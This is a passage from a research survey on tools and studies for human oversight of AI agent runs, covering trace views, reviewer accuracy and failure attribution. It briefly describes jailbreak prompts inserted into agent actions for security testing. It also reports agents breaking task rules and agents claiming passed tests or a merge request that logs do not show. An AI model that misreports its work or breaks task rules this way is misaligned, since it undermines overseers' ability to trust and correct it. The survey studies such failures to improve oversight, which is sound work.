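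The status labels are therefore partly the reviewed system's assessment of itself, which can be wrong. One participant in the study noticed that, under a new plan, the agents had found an article's address but failed to get the information from it, just as they had under the old plan. DiLLS still displayed this as progress. She opened the logs and concluded that the agents had ignored the results of the earlier plan when they assessed their progress. She found this weakness only because she didn't believe the label. In the refund example, a reviewer who believed three "completed" labels would have no reason to open the layer with the outdated rule.

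In the study, twelve developers each diagnosed one failed run with DiLLS and a different one with plain chronological logs. They had 20 minutes for each run. The four runs were again attempts at GAIA questions.

| Measure | Plain logs | DiLLS |
|---|---|---|
| Failures reported per developer | 2.25 | 3.67 |
| Confidence in the findings, out of 5 | 3.42 | 4.50 |
| Failures that all three reviewers of a case found | 20% | 58% |
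| Failures that only one reviewer found | 50% | 17% |

The differences in failures reported and in confidence were statistically significant. DiLLS helped most with faults in the plan itself and with skipped actions, where the agents moved on without doing something they had planned. To spot a skipped action in a plain log, a developer has to remember the plan while reading dozens of messages. DiLLS shows the plan and the actions in the same table. Four participants said they noticed types of failure they used to overlook.

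The study's main weakness is that nobody knew the correct list of failures. Sheng and colleagues asked participants for evidence and a proposed remedy for each failure, which probably discouraged wild guesses. But 3.67 is the number of reported failures, and some of the additional ones could be false alarms or faults that didn't affect the outcome.

The agreement between reviewers is also less reassuring than it looks, because all three people who reviewed a case with DiLLS saw the same summaries and labels. If DiLLS marks an action as failed, all three are likely to report it, whether or not the mark is right. Sheng and colleagues also present the figure as a measure of agreement on types of failure, and they distinguish only four types. Two reviewers could therefore agree that the plan was bad while objecting to different parts of it.

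The participants' higher confidence was justified if the additional findings were correct. To check whether they were, researchers need tasks with known answers, like those in the studies of end users who check an agent's answer.

### Action graphs and what their arrows mean

*AgentSeer* (Wicaksono, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed rules, not a language model, to turn recorded spans into two graphs, so the same trace always produces the same picture. The action graph has a node for every prompt or tool call, in chronological order, with arrows showing how information flows. The component graph has nodes for agents, tools, short-term memory and long-term memory. When a reviewer selects an action, AgentSeer highlights the components involved and shows the action's complete input and output in another panel.

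In the refund trace, the reviewer could start at the payment and follow the arrows back to the second model call, and then to the policy passage. The component graph resembles the structural diagrams from earlier sections, but also shows which recorded actions involved each box. However, neither graph would show the overnight retry job, which is also missing from the agent's telemetry.

AgentSeer can also run security tests. It adds a jailbreak prompt, a text meant to make a model break its rules, to each action in the trace, then reruns the action and scores the result automatically. A tester might find that the agent resists the prompt in a customer's message but follows it when it arrives with the result of a database search. Wicaksono and colleagues demonstrate AgentSeer on six agents that analyse an online shop's sales. Their paper contains no figures from these tests and no user study,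 so it doesn't show whether the interface helps anyone.

*TraceView* (Sajadi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) displays the runs of agents that repair faulty programs. It divides each step into a thought (the model's written reasoning), an action (such as editing a file) and a result (such as the output of a test). One view has a single node for each step, and a more detailed view has three. The reviewer labels each arrow between nodes with one of twelve relations. If a test fails and the agent uses the failure to plan a repair in its next thought, the label is "Informative". If the agent draws the wrong conclusion from the test, the label is "Misinterpretation". The reviewer can then hide everything except, for example, the repetitions, to see where the agent kept repeating itself without making progress.

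Such labels take a lot of work to produce. Sajadi and colleagues mention an earlier project in which two researchers labelled 14,000 pairs of nodes from 120 runs, and the first round alone took months. The labels also describe how one step relates to another, and steps that fit together can still lead to a wrong outcome. In the refund trace, the rule given to the model allowed 30 days, 20 had passed, and the model requested the payment. A careful reviewer would label these relations "Informative" and "Alignment", and the finished graph would not show that anything was wrong.

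Five researchers tried TraceView and filled in a survey. On a scale of 1 to 5, the median score was 5 for whether the graph made a run easier to scan and 4 for whether participants could interpret it without guessing, though one participant gave the latter a 1. The nodes had names such as "T0" and "A0", and participants asked for short summaries instead. Some also found the diagonal lines hard to interpret. The survey had no comparison condition or questions with known answers, and Sajadi and colleagues present it as a source of design ideas.

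### MyAG: three graphs beside a tree

Some agents try several paths and go back when one leads nowhere. A plain list of such a run mixes the steps that led to the answer with those that the agent abandoned. MyAG, a software framework for building agents, keeps them apart. Zhang (2026), in *MyAG*, distinguishes three graphs and compares them to the parts of a computer program:

- the component graph, with the available agents and tools, corresponds to the declaration of variables;
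- the workflow graph, with the order of steps and the conditions for stopping, corresponds to the program's logic;
- the search graph, with the states and branches of an actual run, corresponds to the program's state while it runs.

MyAG's dashboard shows the trace on the left as a tree, where a reviewer can open agent systems nested inside others. The right side shows the three graphs, the values of the variables at the selected step, and charts of the time and text that each part used. A reviewer can therefore compare the designed workflow with the path of one run on the same screen. The refund assistant's search graph would be a single line, since the agent tries only one path.

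Zhang used MyAG's records to measure where time goes when an agent browses the web. Scrolling made up 29% of the agent's actions but only 11% of the time spent on actions. When the software repeatedly returned to the most promising earlier state, resetting took 11.4% of the total time, compared with 1.3% when the agent followed a single path. Someone who replays runs many times to test an edit would face similar delays. These measurements show the records are detailed enough to compare designs, but Zhang didn't test whether the dashboard helps people understand a run.

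### AgentGUI: follow a run and redirect it

*AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) is for people who have several agents working at once, perhaps for hours. It shows each agent as a worker at a desk in a pixel-art office. Each desk leads to four views of that agent's trace: a feed that separates reasoning from tool calls and their results, a timeline, a technical log of every model call, and a console with the commands the agent ran. A separate tab shows the files the agent has produced.

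AgentGUI lets users intervene while the agent works. A new message immediately interrupts and redirects the agent, whereas a change to the written task takes effect after the agent finishes its current turn. Users can also switch to a more capable model mid-task. AgentGUI also has an automated manager, a language model that breaks the task into criteria, looks for evidence in the trace and the files, and either marks the task as solved or sends the agent back to work with comments.

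In one study, eight participants answered 14 or 15 questions about each of two runs, such as how the agent had divided its time or which files it had written. They viewed one run in AgentGUI and the other in the standard dashboard of Hermes, the agent software that had produced both. Participants took 90 seconds per question and answered 93% correctly with AgentGUI, compared with 145 seconds and 80% with the dashboard. Both differences were statistically significant, though Zhao and colleagues point out that a single score of 50% lowered the dashboard's average.

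These questions had known answers, so the result is easier to interpret than the number of failures reported with DiLLS. But they mostly tested whether participants could find information when told where to look. Participants saved the most time on questions about output files (74 seconds) and the division of time (59 seconds), for which AgentGUI has a files tab and a chart. In one run, the agent broke the rules of its task by writing the answers to the practice questions into its final prompt. A safety assessor would most want to know whether participants noticed this, but the results don't show it because they are reported only as averages for each type of question.

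Zhao and colleagues tested the automated manager separately, without human participants. Small language models of four sizes had to produce 15 files from a made-up patient record. After one round of comments from the manager, the completion rate rose for all four sizes, with the largest increase from 44% to 78%. The scoring program checked only that the files existed, so an agent could get full marks for files with the wrong contents. The researchers didn't test whether people can use AgentGUI to steer an agent well, and leave this for future work.

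### Looking and intervening

Among the six interfaces, only AGDebugger and AgentGUI let a reviewer change what the agents do next.

| Interface | What a reviewer can do besides reading and filtering | When |
|---|---|---|
| DiLLS | Nothing | – |
| MyAG's dashboard | Nothing; the framework can return to earlier states, but its search strategy chooses them | – |
| TraceView | Label actions and relations | After the run |
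| AgentSeer | Start automated attacks on single actions | After the run |
| AGDebugger | Pause, send messages, edit an earlier message and run again from there | During or after the run |
| AgentGUI | Interrupt the agent, change its task or switch its model | During the run |

The ability to intervene during a run is useful only if there is time to use it. In the constructed trace, the model finishes its refund request at 7.4 seconds, and the payment tool starts immediately. A supervisor watching the run live in AgentGUI couldn't read the request before the money was sent. A developer could step through the messages in AGDebugger and stop before the payment, but nobody can do this for every customer. To make such payments stoppable, the shop has to add a delay, for example by sending refunds to the approver whenever a customer mentions a manager's promise. The approver would then need to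 see the policy passage and the date of its last update, along with the amount and the customer's name.

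## Do views of a run make reviewers more accurate or only more confident?

Developers who used DiLLS's layered summaries reported more failures and were more confident, but the study had no list of the actual failures to check their reports against. In 2026, two research teams ran studies in which the correct answers were known. In both, a new view saved time and raised confidence, but neither team found a clear increase in the number of wrong answers people caught.

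### Errors that people missed in Magentic-UI

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies with twelve participants each, all employees of a large technology company with some experience of agents. The studies used Magentic-UI, an interface for a computer-use agent that operates a web browser for the user. The interface shows the agent's plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. Users can edit the plan before the run, take over the browser, and approve or reject actions that the agent can't undo.

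In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once, since people are likely to do other work while a slow agent runs.

| Task | Completed attempts | Wrong results | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a pizza from a certain restaurant in the shopping cart | 9 | 1 | The log listed three items, but the cart had two |
| Save all the tuna appetizers from a recipe website | 10 | 5 | The agent usually didn't scroll down to the appetizer section |
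| Work out what a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium | 12 | 10 | The agent often guessed the youth price |

In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent estimated the youth price because it couldn't find the real one. Three participants noticed, but none of them calculated the correct saving. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official website but trusted it anyway.

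These figures combine the agent's mistakes with the users' failure to correct them, and nobody did the tasks with a different view for comparison. They show that a detailed trace and the ability to intervene were not enough for users to correct every mistake, but not how much the trace's design contributed to the failures.

### When the process looks reasonable

For the second study, the researchers made three kinds of summary by hand:

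- a flowchart, with the main actions as boxes in order;
- a citation view, which explains the answer in a short text with links to the evidence;
- a specification view, which has a checklist of requirements for a correct answer and a list of assumptions the agent made.

Participants looked at finished runs and decided whether the answer was correct, wrong or impossible to confirm. They could click on an item to open a screenshot with the relevant part highlighted, and the full trace was always available.

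| View | Wrong answers judged correctly | Correct answers judged correctly | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process seemed reasonable. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues think the flowchart did worst because it shows little besides that process. In the constructed refund trace, a flowchart would read "search the return rules, read the order, pay €80". A careful employee would take the same steps, and the flowchart would not show that the return rules were out of date.

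The specification view might do better here, but only if whoever writes its list of assumptions thinks to include "the policy index is up to date". Participants also found this view disconnected from the agent's work. They went back to the full trace eight times with it, compared with four times with the flowchart and twice with the citation view.

The ranking of the three views is weak evidence. The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 correct judgements out of 23. Each view had its own set of tasks, with only two wrong answers per set, so one unusually hard task could account for much of the difference. Participants also spent longest on the specification view, which may have helped them. But time can't be the whole explanation, because they spent longer on wrong answers with the flowchart than with the citation view (427 seconds compared with 294) and caught fewer of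 them.

### Faster checks and more confident mistakes

The third study tested an interface that combined the specification view with the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and clicking it scrolled to the matching text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with a copy of the original Magentic-UI trace. Half the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer, could search the web freely, and rated their confidence in each judgement from 1 to 7.

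| Measure | Original trace | New interface | Hedges' g (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time to find an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence after missing an error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |
| Confidence after accepting a correct answer | 5.05 | 4.71 | −0.23 (−0.84 to 0.35) |

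Hedges' g expresses a difference between two averages relative to how much individual results vary:

g = J × (average with new interface − average with original trace) / s

Here s is the standard deviation (the typical spread of results), pooled over the two conditions. J is slightly below 1 and corrects for small samples, which tend to exaggerate the effect. For the time to find an error, the difference is −41 seconds and s is about 62 seconds, which gives −0.67 before the correction and −0.65 after it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues follow the convention that 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. These labels don't measure the practical importance of saving 41 seconds, which depends on how many answers a reviewer has to check.

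The confidence interval for accuracy, meaning the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, runs from a medium-sized loss to a large gain, so the study can't show that the interface has no effect on accuracy. The interval for time also includes zero. Only the interval for the rise in confidence after a missed error excludes zero, and it does so narrowly. Twelve participants are enough to expose faults in an interface and perhaps to detect a very large effect, but too few to measure a moderate one.

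The paper's averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each interface. Accuracy was slightly higher with the new interface only because participants rejected no correct answers, compared with two when they used the original trace. The catch rate of 13 in 24 is also a rough estimate, compatible with a true rate between about 35% and 72%.

The confidence ratings are more worrying. With the original trace, participants were less sure when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a correct one (3.64 vs. 5.05). With the new interface, they were about equally sure in both cases (4.82 vs. 4.71). Suppose the shop in the constructed example asks a second employee to check any refund that the first approved with low confidence. This check would catch some mistakes if confidence followed the pattern seen with the original trace, but hardly any if it followed the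 pattern seen with the new interface. The comparison is tentative because it rests on eleven missed errors per interface, possibly made by different people on different tasks.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks contributed to the false confidence. The researchers placed the ticks according to the agent's own account, so a requirement the agent wrongly claimed to have met also got one. In the refund trace, "within the return period" would get a tick, because 20 days is less than the 30 allowed by the outdated rule.

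### HANSEL: checking the evidence on the page

Another approach is to show reviewers the web pages an answer came from. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) first examined 96 runs of web agents to see how much of each trace a reviewer needs. The average run had about 12 steps on 5 pages, but only 3 steps and 2 pages were relevant to checking the answer. The rest were dead ends, failed attempts and routine navigation.

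HANSEL uses a language model to pick the relevant pages, then reopens them as live web pages with the agent's filters and search terms restored and the evidence highlighted in red. In one example, the agent had searched for apartments in Highland Park instead of Detroit. The reviewer can see the wrong location, change it on the page and get the correct results without starting again.

About 80% of the pages HANSEL selects are relevant, and it finds about 86% of all relevant pages. A reviewer who looks only at HANSEL's selection will therefore sometimes miss a relevant page.

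Fourteen people, mostly students or staff from a range of fields at a research university, each checked eight of the agent's answers, half of which were wrong. They used HANSEL for four and a standard chat interface with source links for the other four. Both interfaces included the step-by-step trace. Participants had to submit the correct answer, not just notice when the agent was wrong.

| Measure | Chat interface | HANSEL |
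|---|---|---|
| Average time for correctly completed tasks | 168 seconds | 130 seconds |
| Correct final answers, all tasks | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Correct final answers when the agent was wrong | 60.7% | 67.9% |
| Confidence, out of 7 | 4.82 | 6.05 |

The differences in time and confidence were statistically significant, but the difference in accuracy was not (p = 0.29). When the agent was wrong, accuracy rose from 17 to 19 correct answers out of 28. Zhang and colleagues don't report confidence separately for right and wrong answers, so it isn't clear whether the increase in confidence was justified.

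The recordings show that participants using the chat interface often spent time repeating the agent's search in their own browser. They finished only 2 of their 42 correct tasks without leaving the interface, compared with 23 of 46 with HANSEL. Staying in HANSEL saves time when it shows the right pages, but it also means fewer independent checks. Some participants only checked that the agent had taken the expected steps, and accepted the answer without asking whether those steps were right.

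HANSEL is probably most useful when evidence is missing. In one run the researchers examined, the agent named a wheelchair-accessible bar from general knowledge without opening any page that confirmed it. An empty list of evidence pages makes this obvious. In the refund trace, however, HANSEL would highlight the sentence "Customers can return goods within 30 days" from the policy index, which would support the wrong payment.

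### What agents report about their own work

Many users read only the agent's final message, not a trace or a page of evidence. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such messages with what agents did in 5,851 coding sessions by real developers. The scaffolding logged every tool call, so the researchers had a record the agents hadn't written.

On average, a report mentioned 9.4% of the agent's actions. A low figure was inevitable, because the median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. Reports were almost as complete in sessions where developers later changed or removed the agent's code as in the others, with a difference of about 1.6 percentage points, so low coverage doesn't indicate to a reviewer that the work needs correcting.

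Some claims had nothing in the log to support them. One agent reported that all tests had passed, but it had only searched the test files, not run them. Another reported creating a request to merge its code, although the log contained no such action. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich couldn't establish how common such claims are. They used a language model to classify whether the log supported each claim, then checked 99 of the classifications by hand. The model marked 67% of these claims as supported, compared with 36% in the human check. Agreement was so poor that they drew no conclusions from this measure.

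They also found that when an agent departed from its plan, its report tended to resemble the plan more than the actions. To measure this, they reduced the plan, the log and the report to sequences made up of six action types, such as reading and writing. They calculated how much of the report's sequence also occurred, in the same order, in the plan and in the log, and subtracted the log's share from the plan's, so a positive score means the report is closer to the plan. The median score was zero, but scores rose as agents departed further from their plans (Spearman correlation 0.55, where 1 means the rankings match perfectly).

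Part of this relationship follows from how the score is calculated. If the agent carried out every planned step in order, anything in the report that matches the plan also matches the log, so the score can't be positive. The more the agent departs from its plan, the higher the score can go. But a large departure doesn't guarantee a positive score, so reports probably do drift somewhat towards the plan, though less than the correlation suggests. The score is based on the order of action types and doesn't measure whether a report is true.

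The study examined the reports without human readers, so it doesn't show how they affect reviewers. But its findings are a reason to distrust any view built from an agent's own account. The participant with the failed pizza order believed the claim of three items in the log. A view could reduce this risk by linking a claim such as "all tests pass" to the recorded action that verified it, and marking the claim if no such action exists. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich propose this but haven't tested it.

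### Oversight while the agent is running

The Magentic-UI and HANSEL comparisons concern finished runs, but reviewing finished runs is only part of oversight. The 17 developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* also set limits in advance, planned with the agent and monitored it as it worked.

*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of dividing work between user and agent, with 48 participants on live websites. The strategy affected how often users encountered problematic actions more reliably than it affected whether they could correct them. Plan-based strategies were associated with fewer problematic actions, but they didn't improve users' success in stopping visible ones to the same extent. Interviews and observations suggested that users needed both a control to use and the ability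 to recognise when a risky moment called for their judgement.

In the constructed refund assistant, a rule that sends the approver every claim about a manager's promise would prevent some wrong payments, but it wouldn't help the approver recognise which claims were false. Prevention and detection need separate measurements, because a strategy can improve one without the other.

### Why the developers' results look better

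The DiLLS result seems to conflict with these findings, but the studies asked people to do different things.

| | DiLLS | Third Magentic-UI study | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Developers | Technology employees with some experience of agents | People from a university, most of whom had never used an agent |
| What they knew | The run had failed | The answer might be right or wrong | The answer might be right or wrong |
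| Task | Find the failures and suggest remedies | Accept or reject the answer | Submit the correct answer |
| Measure of success | Number of failures reported | Correct judgements | Correct final answers |

A developer who knows that a run failed can't mistakenly accept it. The main difficulty is finding the faulty step, and a summary plausibly helps with that. A user who doesn't know whether anything is wrong first has to suspect a problem, and the same tidy summary may make that less likely. Both results could therefore be right. AgentGUI's accuracy gain also fits this explanation, since its participants mostly had to find facts they had been asked about.

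The explanation is plausible but untested, because no study has given the same summaries to both kinds of user. People became more confident in all three studies, whether or not there was evidence that they had become more accurate.

*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), which draws on users' accounts of failures, recommends grouping an agent's actions by goals and sub-goals instead of listing them in order, and adding screenshots or short video replays as evidence. The grouping resembles DiLLS's layout. It might help a shop's developers investigate a complaint about a refund, but that wouldn't show that an approver should use the same view to decide whether to pay.

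### What a fair test needs

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) offers a good model for measuring oversight, although it didn't compare different views. In the study, 36 programmers each completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a planted error that made the automatic checks fail in two, and had a planted error that the checks missed in the other two. The instructions warned participants that code could pass the checks and still be wrong.

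In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants failed to fix 43 of the 71 silent errors with usable results. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was almost as high when they missed an error as when they fixed one, so measuring only confidence would have made oversight look much better than it was. Time was more informative, averaging 10.8 minutes for the errors they fixed and 5.8 minutes for those they missed.

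A test of run views also needs planted errors, so that researchers know what there is to find. Some errors should come from runs where every step looks reasonable, like the outdated return rule. Otherwise, a view that exposes only failed or skipped steps would do well. The test needs correct cases too. Without them, a participant who rejects everything gets a perfect score, and researchers can't measure how much good work a suspicious reviewer would block.

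A study comparing views should use the same tasks with every view and vary their order. In the programming study, participants fixed between 8% and 75% of silent errors depending on the task, a much larger gap than the one between the flowchart and the specification view. Order may matter too. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. A failure may make people careful only briefly, though these numbers are small.

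Researchers should report accuracy, time and confidence separately. For accuracy, they should report both the share of wrong cases caught and the share of correct cases accepted, because an interface can improve the second without affecting the first, as the third Magentic-UI study showed. For confidence, they should report separate averages for right and wrong judgements. They should also test views produced by software, as they would be in real use, so that the results include the effects of the software's mistakes. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues made their annotations by hand, and an automatic version might place ticks less accurately.

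Researchers could prepare finished traces from the constructed refund assistant in which half of the refunds are wrong. Participants would see some traces as a plain list and others as a layered summary, and decide whether each refund was justified. In a real shop, far fewer refunds would be wrong, and approvers who rarely see a mistake may check less carefully. A second test with few wrong refunds would show whether a view still helps.

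Such a test would need to be much larger than the existing ones. Suppose reviewers catch 54% of wrong refunds with the list, about the rate in the third Magentic-UI study, and 70% with the summary. To have an 80% chance of detecting this improvement at the 5% significance level, researchers would need about 143 judgements of wrong refunds for each view, compared with 24 in that study. If each participant judged two wrong refunds per view, the test would need about 72 people, assuming that each person's judgements are independent.

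## Can a view show which component caused a failure?

An employee who notices the wrong €80 refund in the constructed trace still has to find out what to repair. The error appears at the payment tool, which sent money the shop didn't owe, so a run view that coloured the failing step red would probably colour the payment. But the payment tool only carried out the model's request, and the model correctly applied the 30-day rule it had received. The fault began in the policy index, or with whoever shortened the return period without updating the index, and that person does not appear in the trace.

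Diagrams can also mislead a reviewer about how to fix a failure, because separate boxes suggest that a team can repair one component without changing the others. This is often true in ordinary software, where a programmer can specify what a component must return and any replacement that meets the specification will work. Learned components rarely have such a specification. Developers train or adjust each one to work with the output of the one before it, including its mistakes, so correcting those mistakes can make the next component perform worse.

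### Simulated repairs to a captioning system

Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, measured this in a system that writes captions for images. It is a pipeline of three learned components:

- the Visual Detector lists words for what is in the image, each with a score, from a vocabulary of 1,000;
- the Language Model turns these words into 500 likely captions without access to the image;
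- the Caption Reranker picks the caption that best matches the image.

Building a better version of each component would have taken months, so the researchers paid people online to simulate one:

1. Workers rated the system's captions for 1,000 images.
2. Workers corrected the output of one component, for example by deleting objects that weren't in the image from the word list.
3. The researchers put the corrected output back into the system and ran the remaining components.
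4. Workers rated the new captions.

A caption counted as satisfactory if most workers rated it 4 or 5 out of 5.

| Repair | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Visual Detector, objects only | 69.1% |
| Visual Detector, activities only | 57.1% |
| Visual Detector, all repairs | 68.0% |
| Language Model | 59.3% |
| Caption Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three components | 86.9% |

Repairing the Caption Reranker helped more than repairing the Visual Detector, which the system's designers had expected to matter most. Correcting the activities gave slightly worse results than no repair, by 7 images in 1,000. Correcting everything in the word list was slightly worse than correcting only the objects, by 11 images in 1,000. Both differences could be due to chance.

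Individual images are better evidence that a repair can do harm. The Visual Detector wrongly listed "computer" for a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses. After workers corrected the list, the caption got worse, because the Language Model gave a low probability to a teddy bear in glasses and produced a caption about a person instead. In another case, a corrected list of activities led to the caption "A woman holding an office".

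Sometimes no single component causes a failure. In one image-captioning system, a caption mentioned a blender that wasn't in the picture. The Visual Detector had listed the word with a low score, the Language Model had used it in an implausible sentence, and the Caption Reranker had chosen that sentence despite the word's low score. A view that highlighted only one of these components as the cause would have been wrong.

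The three repairs gained an average of 10.2, 1.5 and 15.8 percentage points when made separately. These gains add up to 27.5 points, close to the 29.1 gained from all three together, so someone who saw only the averages might wrongly conclude that the components were nearly independent.

The study measures which repair would help most, not where the errors began. The Caption Reranker comes last, so workers who chose among its top ten captions replaced the system's final decision. This helps wherever the fault began, as long as one of the ten captions is good, as it was for 80.8% of the images. The Language Model's score probably understates what a better model could do, because workers deleted its bad captions but wrote no new ones. Human corrections are also closer to perfect than most engineering repairs.

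Nushi and colleagues spent $1,850 on the full set of repairs, so a company could afford to repeat the method. The method works only if people can read and correct what passes between components. People can do this in the constructed refund assistant because its message types, policy passages and refund requests are all readable.

### A better classifier that makes the refund assistant worse

Suppose the shop in the constructed example replaces its intake classifier. The old one gives 90% of requests the right type, and the agent resolves 80% of those and 30% of the rest. The new classifier gives 95% the right type, but its labels are more detailed, such as "refund: changed mind" instead of "refund request". The developers wrote the agent's instructions for the old labels, and the agent now resolves only 74% of the requests that are given the right type.

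| | Old classifier | New classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Routed correctly | 90% | 95% |
| Resolved, if routed correctly | 80% | 74% |
| Resolved, if routed wrongly | 30% | 30% |
| Resolved overall | 75% | 71.8% |

The overall rates are weighted averages:

0.90 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.75

0.95 × 0.74 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.718

If the agent had still resolved 80% of correctly routed requests, the system would have improved to 77.5%. The new classifier makes the system worse if that rate falls below about 77.4%, so a small side effect can cancel a real improvement.

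A dashboard that scores each component would point to the wrong one. Failures after correct routing rise from 18 to 24.7 per 100 requests, while failures after wrong routing fall from 7 to 3.5. The classifier seems to have improved and the agent to have got worse, although the shop changed only the classifier.

If the new classifier still gets the original 90 requests right, the agent must be failing on some requests it used to resolve. It used to resolve 72 of those 90. If it still resolved all 72 and none of the 5 newly routed requests, its rate would be 72 out of 95, or 75.8%, but its actual rate is 74%. The drop therefore can't be explained only by the new requests being harder.

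Epperson and colleagues use the term "cascading errors" for repairs that fix one component and break another. The shop's diagram can't show this error because its boxes and connection 2 are the same before and after the change. To find it, the shop would have to test each classifier, old and new, with both the old instructions and a version rewritten for the new labels. If the agent returns to 80% with the new classifier and the rewritten instructions, the shop should keep the new classifier.

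### Replay as a causal test

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines a mistake in a failed run as decisive if the run would have succeeded with a correct action at that step. The earlier steps stay the same, and the later steps follow from the correction. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest counts as the cause of the failure.

Human experts who label failures have to imagine the corrected run, but a tool with replay, such as AGDebugger, lets a reviewer run it. In the refund trace, the reviewer would restart just after the policy search, change "30 days" to "14 days" in the retrieved passage, and see whether the model still requests the payment.

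Because the model's replies vary, one replay with the edit proves little. The reviewer needs several, plus several without the edit to see how often the run now succeeds anyway. Suppose 3 of 10 replays succeed without the edit and 6 of 10 succeed with it. Fisher's exact test gives the probability, p, of a difference at least this large if the edit had no effect. Here p is about 0.37, so the reviewer hasn't shown that the edit works, though it may. With 8 successes out of 10, p would still be about 0.07, and it would take 9 to bring it below the usual threshold of 0.05. If the true success rates are 30% and 60%, the reviewer needs between 40 and 50 replays of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

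A checkpoint may not restore all the conditions of the original run. By the time of the replay, the order database may contain the first refund, and the vendor may have changed its model. Because payments can't be undone, the replay also needs a test version of the payment tool, which may behave differently from the real one. If the reviewer starts both sets of replays from the same checkpoint, the comparison between them is still fair, but its result may not apply to the original run.

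An edit can also fix the output without correcting the component that caused the failure. If the reviewer added "the limit is now 14 days" to the customer's message, the model would probably refuse the refund, but nothing was wrong with the message. The edit should therefore supply only what a working component would have produced, as the workers' edits did in the captioning study.

A reviewer who tests one edit at a time can miss the causes of a failure when either of two causes would have produced it alone. Suppose a model makes a payment it shouldn't, and either an incorrect 30-day rule or the customer's claim that a manager agreed would be enough on its own. Correcting only the rule or removing only the claim would not stop the payment, so the reviewer would wrongly conclude that neither caused it.

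Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, avoid the model's randomness by replaying its actions. They use τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated airline or shop customers and the final state of a database determines success. For each point in a failed run, they apply the agent's changes up to that point and then the benchmark's correct actions. The decisive step is the first change after which the correct final state can no longer be reached.

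Only 66 of 596 failures (11%) had one decisive step. In the rest, the agent usually stopped too early without having spoiled anything. With the same model acting as the agent, the share of failures with a decisive step was 36% for airline tasks and 2% for shop tasks. A reviewer who expects a decisive step in every failure will often look for one that doesn't exist.

This method finds the step after which the system can no longer recover, which may come long after the origin of the fault. In the refund trace it would mark the payment, assuming the shop can't take the money back. The shop would learn that a check has to come before the payment, but nothing about the policy index.

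### How well language models locate faults

Replays take time, so researchers have tried using language models to find the faulty step in a trace. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on 148 traces of agents that answer research questions or repair software. Human experts had marked 841 errors in these traces, and the models had to identify the location and type of each one. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got both right for 18.3% of errors in the research traces and 5.0% in the software traces, or about 11% overall. The software traces were too long for three of the models to process. All the models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores probably understate what current ones can do.

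In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, Who&When, the task is only to identify the decisive error and the agent responsible. The benchmark has 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. The best method for naming the agent, giving GPT-4o the whole log at once, was right 53.5% of the time. The best method for naming the exact step, showing GPT-4o the log one step at a time, was right 14.2% of the time. Naming the agent is easier because, as *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out, one agent may act many times in a run, and choosing any of its steps identifies the right agent.

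*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results on the same failures. The method prompts a model to work out which steps used the results of earlier ones, mark suspicious steps, trace how each error spread, and then choose the decisive step. In one run, an agent retrieved a table of film rankings, another overlooked a film in it, and a later step gave the wrong total. DeFA correctly traced the error to the step that overlooked the film.

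Deng and colleagues also used Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark with more certain labels. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's makers inserted one error into each of a set of successful runs and kept only the runs that then failed. The table gives the range across three 2026 models, except in the first row.

| Benchmark | Method | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | GPT-4o in 2025, best method for each column | 53.5% | 14.2% |
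| Who&When | Whole trace in one prompt | 62.0–62.5% | 14.7–17.9% |
| Who&When | DeFA | 68.5–72.3% | 48.9–52.7% |
| Who&When Pro, text | Whole trace in one prompt | 67.4–71.9% | 68.3–71.7% |
| Who&When Pro, text | DeFA | 75.3–85.4% | 76.3–80.3% |

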